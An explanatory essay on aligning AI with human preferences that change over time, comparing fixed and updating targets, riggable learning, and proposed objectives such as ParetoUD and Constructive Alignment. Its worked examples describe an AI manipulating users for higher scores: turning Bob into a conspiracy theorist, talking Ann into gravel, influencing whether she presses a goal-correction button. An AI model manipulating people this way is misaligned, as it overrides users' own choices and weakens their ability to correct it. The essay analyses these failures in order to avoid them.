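Suppose training did produce an AI that served what people wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. An assistant with a fixed target would refuse. If she were giving in to a craving, she might thank it the next day. But it would also refuse if she had recovered, or had decided after long thought to worry less about food.

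### Rigid theories of value

Moral philosophers have faced a similar choice. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that explain what is good or right by how people would respond to it under suitable conditions. These theories appeal partly because they connect judging something to be good with wanting it. But as Vallentyne illustrated with torture, if people's responses changed, what counts as right would change too, unless the theory refers rigidly to the responses we have now.

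In *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted 1999), David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. He denied that if we had been disposed differently, different things would therefore have been values, but admitted that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this. According to Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

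Vallentyne listed Lewis among the defenders of rigid theories, and argued that such theories are a form of objectivism. People disapprove of an action because of something about it, such as the pain it causes. If several features provoke disapproval, we can combine them into one, such as "causes pain, or breaks an agreement, or deceives someone". Once a rigid theory has fixed whose disapproval counts, an action provokes that disapproval exactly when it has the combined feature, whatever situation we describe. Vallentyne treated two features as the same if nothing could have either without the other, so he concluded that wrongness simply is the feature people disapprove of.

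An AI's goal only has to rank outcomes, and two features that always go together rank them the same way. So it makes no difference to the goal if someone objects to the last step by saying that "green and heavy" and "heavy and green" are different features, even though the same things have both.

People's responses keep a smaller role in a rigid theory. They help explain which feature we mean by "wrong" and give us a way to discover it. Ann's answers likewise help an AI with a fixed target discover what that target is.

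Rigidity also protects less than it seems to. If a theory defines "wrong" by the responses of the speaker's own society, the word works like "now", and each speaker fixes its reference afresh. People who had come to approve of torture would therefore speak truly when they called it permissible. Vallentyne mentioned a way to avoid this, which is to fix the reference once, in an original act of naming, and let later speakers inherit it. People who approved of torture would then be mistaken, but so would everyone who rejected slavery if the original speakers had approved of it.

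Designers can have an AI aim at whatever people prefer each time it acts, in which case changing people changes its next target. Or they can fix the target to what people prefer at one time, and it will stay the same whether people later become better or worse.

### Starting from the wrong preferences

A goal fixed to people's preferences at one time preserves any faults those preferences had. Carroll and colleagues return to Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and suppose that he already is one when the AI starts. Under those initial preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow drifted back to his natural state, in which he wants none of this, the AI would change him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodically retraining the AI on Bob's latest preferences might not change this, because if asked, he would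 say that he wanted to stay as he was.

Lock-in can also be less dramatic. If a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Anchoring the goal to what Bob wanted the day before this AI was switched on protects him from this AI, but not from earlier influences, which could include the previous version of the same system.

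Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a more gradual process, in which assistants hold people close to values they used to have. In a simplified version with one person, let *v* be the person's values, *m* the assistant's model of them, and *e* the values that would best suit the person's circumstances. All three are positions on a scale. At each step,

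- *m* increases by λ(*v* − *m*), as the assistant learns about the person;
- *v* increases by α(*m* − *v*) + *k*(*e* − *v*), as the assistant draws the person towards its model and experience draws them towards *e*.

If circumstances change steadily, by *d* per step, it follows that the person ends up behind them by

(*d*/*k*)(1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the gap would be *d*/*k*. With the assistant, it is five times as large when α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. If the assistant never updates its model (λ = 0), the gap keeps growing.

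The full model adds social influence and random exploration. Tomašev and colleagues concluded that keeping α, which they call alignment strength, constant could stop people from adapting in time, and that more adaptive systems might do better. They also described "trust traps", in which a person and an assistant can stay well matched while both fall behind, because people in the model use an assistant more when it matches their values.

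These results depend on the assumption that assistants pull people back towards their recorded values. The model also assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, which avoids the question of whether a given change is an improvement.

Tom McCabe raised that question in 2008, in a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He imagined that an outside power had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, including being murdered. He asked whether an AI should change people back, forcibly stop them from killing each other, however much this distressed them, or accept their new preferences and create more people so that there could be more murders. He also asked whether Yudkowsky's design would read humanity's preferences once or keep updating them.

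One commenter replied that the AI would use the earlier morality, which might or might not require it to reverse the reprogramming. McCabe said this described what such an AI would do, while he had asked what it should do. Another commenter was happy for the AI to change everyone back and refused to take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe answered that someone from 1800 might have dismissed modern arguments against slavery in the same way. The second commenter accepted the general point but made an exception for murder.

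McCabe's comparison is a good one, because a fixed target would treat the two changes alike. It would have preserved both our objection to murder and the preferences of a slave owner in 1800. To tell the changes apart, we have to know how each came about or whether it was an improvement, and a record of what people wanted doesn't include either.

### Correcting an AI while it runs

If designers can't say in advance which changes to accept, they could let people revise the goal later. But this would almost certainly make the AI's learning process riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues warned, because people decide whether to revise the goal partly in response to what the AI does.

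For example, suppose the AI's target is Ann's vegetable garden, but she can press a button that changes the target to a gravel yard. As in earlier examples, a vegetable garden scores 6 if vegetables are the target, and a gravel yard scores 10 if gravel is. The AI waits to see whether she presses the button and then makes whichever is the target. The probabilities here are invented:

| What the AI does first | Chance that Ann presses the button | Expected score |
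|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about gravel | 10% | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 |
| Praises gravel | 60% | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4 |

The anchor had removed the AI's reason to persuade her, but the button restores it. If gravel scored lower than vegetables, the AI would have a reason to talk her out of pressing the button.

People can make some corrections without a button. If the AI has misread Ann's diary and she tells it so, she gives it evidence about what she wanted at the start, which is what it is trying to learn. But no amount of such evidence would lead the AI to serve a preference she formed later, or to conclude that its designers had picked the wrong anchor. Someone has to change the goal itself to correct either of those.

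An AI that ignores later changes to its goal when it plans would have no reason to influence Ann's use of the button, but it would have no reason to keep the button working either. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for learning processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. For instance, if praising gravel raised the chance of a press only from 10% to 12%, the AI would gain 0.08, which a small loss elsewhere could outweigh. They leave open whether a useful process of this kind exists.

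### Compromises between old and new preferences

Carroll and colleagues compared several objectives that neither freeze people's preferences nor simply follow them. Four of these are:

| Objective | Rule | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | Use the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for improvements in people's preferences that need the AI's help, and can still favour changing people |
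| Constrained real-time reward | Use the person's preferences at the time, but keep them as they would have been without the AI | Often leaves nothing to do except stay inactive |
| Privileged reward | Score everything by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allow only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have, then pick one that can't be improved by some of them without doing worse by others | Inaction may be the only policy allowed |

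The first two treat what would have happened without the AI as the standard. Yet people left alone can develop an addiction or grow more prejudiced. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that people always die without intervention, which doesn't make it right for them to die. The standard also suits educational assistants and therapy chatbots badly, because people use them largely to change. A tutor could not pass on a love of mathematics if it had to leave a pupil's interests exactly as they would have been without it.

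Privileged reward works if designers choose the right preferences. Yudkowsky proposed one candidate in 2004, which is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Another is a person's present preferences, corrected for known biases. Vallentyne reported the objection to the corresponding theories in ethics that perfectly rational and benevolent judges may be so unlike us that it is unclear why their reactions should guide us. Carroll and colleagues add that people may be unable to reach the states of mind they aspire to.

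ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", needs no such ideal. For every set of preferences *p* that the person could come to have, it requires

*V*ₚ(policy) ≥ *V*ₚ(inaction),

where *V*ₚ is the expected total reward according to *p*. Suppose a pupil has no interest in mathematics but could come to love it. These invented scores are relative to inaction:

| Policy | By the pupil's present preferences | By the preferences of a pupil who loves mathematics |
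|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Give a few enjoyable lessons | 1 | 4 |
| Give a demanding course | −1 | 20 |

The rule picks the enjoyable lessons over the demanding course because the course is a small loss by the pupil's present preferences, and a gain of 20 by other preferences can't make up for that. The rule therefore avoids a weakness of real-time reward, which had to compare one self's gains with another's losses.

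However, every reachable self has a veto, including selves the AI would never produce. If the AI were persuasive enough to make the pupil hate mathematics, the self who hates mathematics would be reachable too, and might veto even the enjoyable lessons. Other things being equal, the rule therefore becomes stricter as an AI gets better at changing people. That may be good for safety, but it would also stop the most capable tutors from teaching.

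Dispositional theories of value have a related problem when people's responses differ. Egan (2012) called this recurring problem "nonconvergence" in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. On the simple theory that Vallentyne used, an action is wrong if everyone relevant would disapprove of it, permissible if they would all approve, and neither if they disagree. Vallentyne could accept a few such cases, but he thought too many would make the theory implausible. ParetoUD has to treat most disagreements about an AI's actions as a reason not to act, so it is useful only if the person's possible selves agree about a lot.

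*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes its test. This slightly overstates the problem, since the rule selects inaction only if no other policy that passes the test is better according to at least one set of preferences. But the objection is right when the selves disagree sharply, as Bob's do. Carroll and colleagues respond that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

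### Which changes are legitimate?

None of these objectives directly specifies which changes in a person are acceptable. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her work on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate.

They listed Derek Parfit's 1984 book among the works that implicitly score a life by someone's initial preferences. His arguments and their own results led them to doubt that any definition of the best policy for changing preferences can be definitive. They still thought that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help one another without a theory of this kind.

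Richard Pettigrew proposed a way to combine a person's different selves. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. Pettigrew's proposal is about people's own decisions, but designers could try it as a goal for an AI. Suppose Ann's earlier preferences have weight *a* and her later ones 1 − *a*. With the same scores for gardens as before, consider two situations:

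- Ann would go on wanting vegetables, but the AI could talk her into wanting gravel. Leaving her alone and planting vegetables scores 6. Persuading her and laying gravel scores 10(1 − *a*), so the AI persuades her if *a* is below 0.4.
- Ann has come to want gravel for reasons of her own. Vegetables score 6*a* and gravel scores 10(1 − *a*), so the AI lays gravel if *a* is below 0.625.

A weight of one half therefore handles both situations well, since the AI neither persuades Ann nor ignores her change of mind. But if the AI could get Ann to want something that scored 20, it would persuade her at that weight, because half of 20 is 10, which is more than 6. A higher weight would prevent this, but designers would have to choose it before they knew which new wants the AI could find. The weights are also the same whether a later self learned something or was manipulated.

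Another approach is to judge a change in preferences by its cause. Yudkowsky approved of changes that come from learning a fact and disapproved of those that come from being given a drug. He recognised that some religious fundamentalists might value never changing at all. He thought it was always legitimate for people to respond to facts, but called this his own moral judgement.

Someone might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear arguments, so Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should consider every order and look for what the results have in common. A commenter asked how the AI would decide what to include, and whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument. The objection is fair, because looking for agreement among the results is useful only once someone has decided which influences are legitimate.

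Even legitimate changes in people's preferences can be impossible to judge beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that certain experiences change both what people know and who they are. They take her argument as a reason not to hold people to their current values, because doing so might prevent such experiences.

### Governing influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes putting limits on how an AI may influence people's preferences, instead of having it match a fixed set of them. The AI still aims at something, namely its best estimate of the person's true well-being, but it may only use policies that meet certain constraints. The paper treats preferences as having four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments bound up with a person's identity, and abstract values. It suggests five constraints:

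- Inner coherence: the total conflict between these layers, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person must not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences.
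- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Some of these address cases that a fixed target handles badly. If the user in the opening example had changed her mind about food because of a false belief, epistemic integrity would allow correcting that belief. If she had thought the matter over and would not regret her decision, reflective endorsement would allow it.

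Reflective endorsement has a weakness of its own, because the judge is the person as the AI has left them. After his conversion, Bob would endorse what happened to him. The other constraints, especially bounded influence, would have to prevent this. If *p*ₜ is the person's preferences at step *t*, π the AI's policy and π₀ the baseline policy, the gap at each step is

Δₜ = distance(average *p*ₜ under π, average *p*ₜ under π₀).

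Each gap must stay below one limit, and the sum of the gaps below another.

This formula compares averages, so it can miss large effects on individuals. If an AI tossed a coin to decide which of two political parties to push someone hard towards, the average might not change. Measuring the distance between whole distributions would detect these pushes. Comparing averages also misses an agent's influence on a learning process that is merely influenceable.

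The limit on the sum has a different drawback. Even a small permanent change, such as a new taste for reading, will exceed any fixed limit if the period is long enough, because a change of size *s* adds *s* at every step, or *sn* over *n* steps.

The choice of baseline matters here too. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor for education, and acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention may be wrong for people affected by addiction, discrimination or violence. The paper calls its constraints one possible set and leaves open how to measure most of the quantities in them. Designers would still have to make moral decisions in advance, but about limits on change rather than which preferences to serve.

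### A snapshot that allows for change

A defender of fixed targets can reply that a snapshot can include people's views about how they want to change, as in Hibbard's proposal. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that an AI should do what its creator would have wanted when it was created. The creator would presumably want the AI to respect most of their later wishes, but not to change them into someone who wants something strange and easy to provide.

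For example, Ann might decide in March that if she comes to prefer gravel after seeing other gardens and thinking it over, she should get gravel, but if the AI talks her into it, she should get vegetables. The AI could then take this whole rule as its target:

| What happens after March | Target fixed as vegetables | Target is whatever Ann wants at the end | Target fixed as Ann's rule from March |
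|---|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't change her mind | Vegetables | Vegetables | Vegetables |
| Ann sees a friend's gravel yard and comes to prefer gravel | Vegetables | Gravel | Gravel |
| The AI talks Ann into gravel | Vegetables | Gravel | Vegetables |

The reference is still rigid, because the rule from March applies whatever happens later. This is a good reply to the objection that fixing a target must lock people into their earlier preferences. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that the starting point includes a specification of how it changes.

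The rule needs careful wording. If a gravel yard scores 10 after an approved change of mind and a vegetable garden scores 6, the AI has a reason to get the friend to invite Ann round. Even if both gardens scored the same, the AI would still have that reason if gravel were more likely to succeed. Ann's rule would have to cover visits the AI arranged and any other indirect way of changing her mind.

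The reply works less well for people who start in a bad state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, his views about how he should change may themselves be partly a result of manipulation. Designers could exclude those views, but they would then be overriding his preferences on their own moral grounds. And if Ann has never thought about how she might change, or can't yet imagine how a new experience would change her, her snapshot may contain nothing useful on the question.

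Toby Ord pointed out another difficulty, which is that a person's present self might approve of their next self, who approves of a third that the first would have rejected. He asked whether two good changes had then made a bad one. Yudkowsky regarded such a sequence as progress, and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. If he is right, Ann's rule from March should give way to whatever rule she approves of in May, and that rule to a later one. But an AI that could influence each step might then lead her, with her approval every time, to preferences she would have rejected in March.
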